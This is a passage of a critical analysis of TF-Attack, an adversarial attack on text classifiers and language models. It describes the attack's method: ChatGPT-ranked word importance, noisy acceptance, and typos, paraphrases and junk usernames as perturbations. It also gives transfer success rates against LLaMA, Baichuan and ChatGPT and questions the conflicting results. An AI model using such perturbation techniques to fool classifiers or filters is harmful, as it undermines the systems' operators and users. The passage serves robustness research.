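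TF-Attack instead uses ChatGPT to sort the words into five levels of importance, then replaces words from the same level together. It still uses the source model to evaluate the results, but adds random noise to the measured fall in confidence. The noise is meant to keep the search from ending just because it has fooled the source model, even if some successful examples are lost.

This is an actual case of noisy acceptance, which the discussion of random attacks could illustrate only with invented numbers. The description doesn't specify the size or distribution of the noise, or whether it affects the acceptance test, the step rule or both. That matters because noise can also cause an attack that tests many candidates to accept failures.

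The attack combines nine kinds of change, including typing errors, added punctuation, paraphrases and meaningless usernames. In one film review, it changed "enamored" to "charmed", misspelled "creation" as "crekation" and added "@kjdjq2" at the end.

The transfer test used IMDB reviews. The paper lists BERT-Attack's success rates and TF-Attack's gains over them, and the table shows their sums. LLaMA is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, which was released in July 2023. Baichuan, a Chinese family of language models, also dates from 2023, and ChatGPT first appeared in November 2022. The paper doesn't specify which versions of Baichuan and ChatGPT it used.

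| Target | Examples built on BERT: BERT-Attack → TF-Attack | Examples built on LLaMA: BERT-Attack → TF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 19.8% → 78.3% | 21.7% → 59.1% |
| LSTM | 19.4% → 50.6% | 22.0% → 67.8% |
| BERT | source model | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| LLaMA | 8.7% → 50.5% | source model |
| Baichuan | 19.6% → 42.0% | 27.2% → 48.8% |
| ChatGPT | 12.6% → 35.0% | 16.2% → 38.6% |

If these figures are right, filtering out difficult texts explains little of the improvement, because TF-Attack's success rate on the source models was also higher, slightly for BERT and by 12.4 points for LLaMA. The share of words changed doesn't explain it either. In a separate test on LLaMA, TF-Attack changed 9.9% of the words in IMDB reviews and BERT-Attack changed 9.6%.

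But another set of results casts doubt on the size of the gains. In those results, three other models average 70.2% accuracy on the examples TF-Attack built on BERT. In the table, even the three targets that these examples fooled least often were fooled 42.5% of the time on average, which would leave their accuracy below 58%. The two sets of results conflict unless the second test used different targets.

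Li, Chen and colleagues tested the typing errors and other extra changes separately, but only for success on the source model, where these changes made little difference on IMDB. No experiment compares transfer with and without the noise. The gains in the table could therefore come from ChatGPT's ranking, the extra kinds of change, the noise or a combination. Some may also come from altered meaning, since people's agreement with the correct label fell from 88% on the original IMDB reviews to 79% on TF-Attack's versions.
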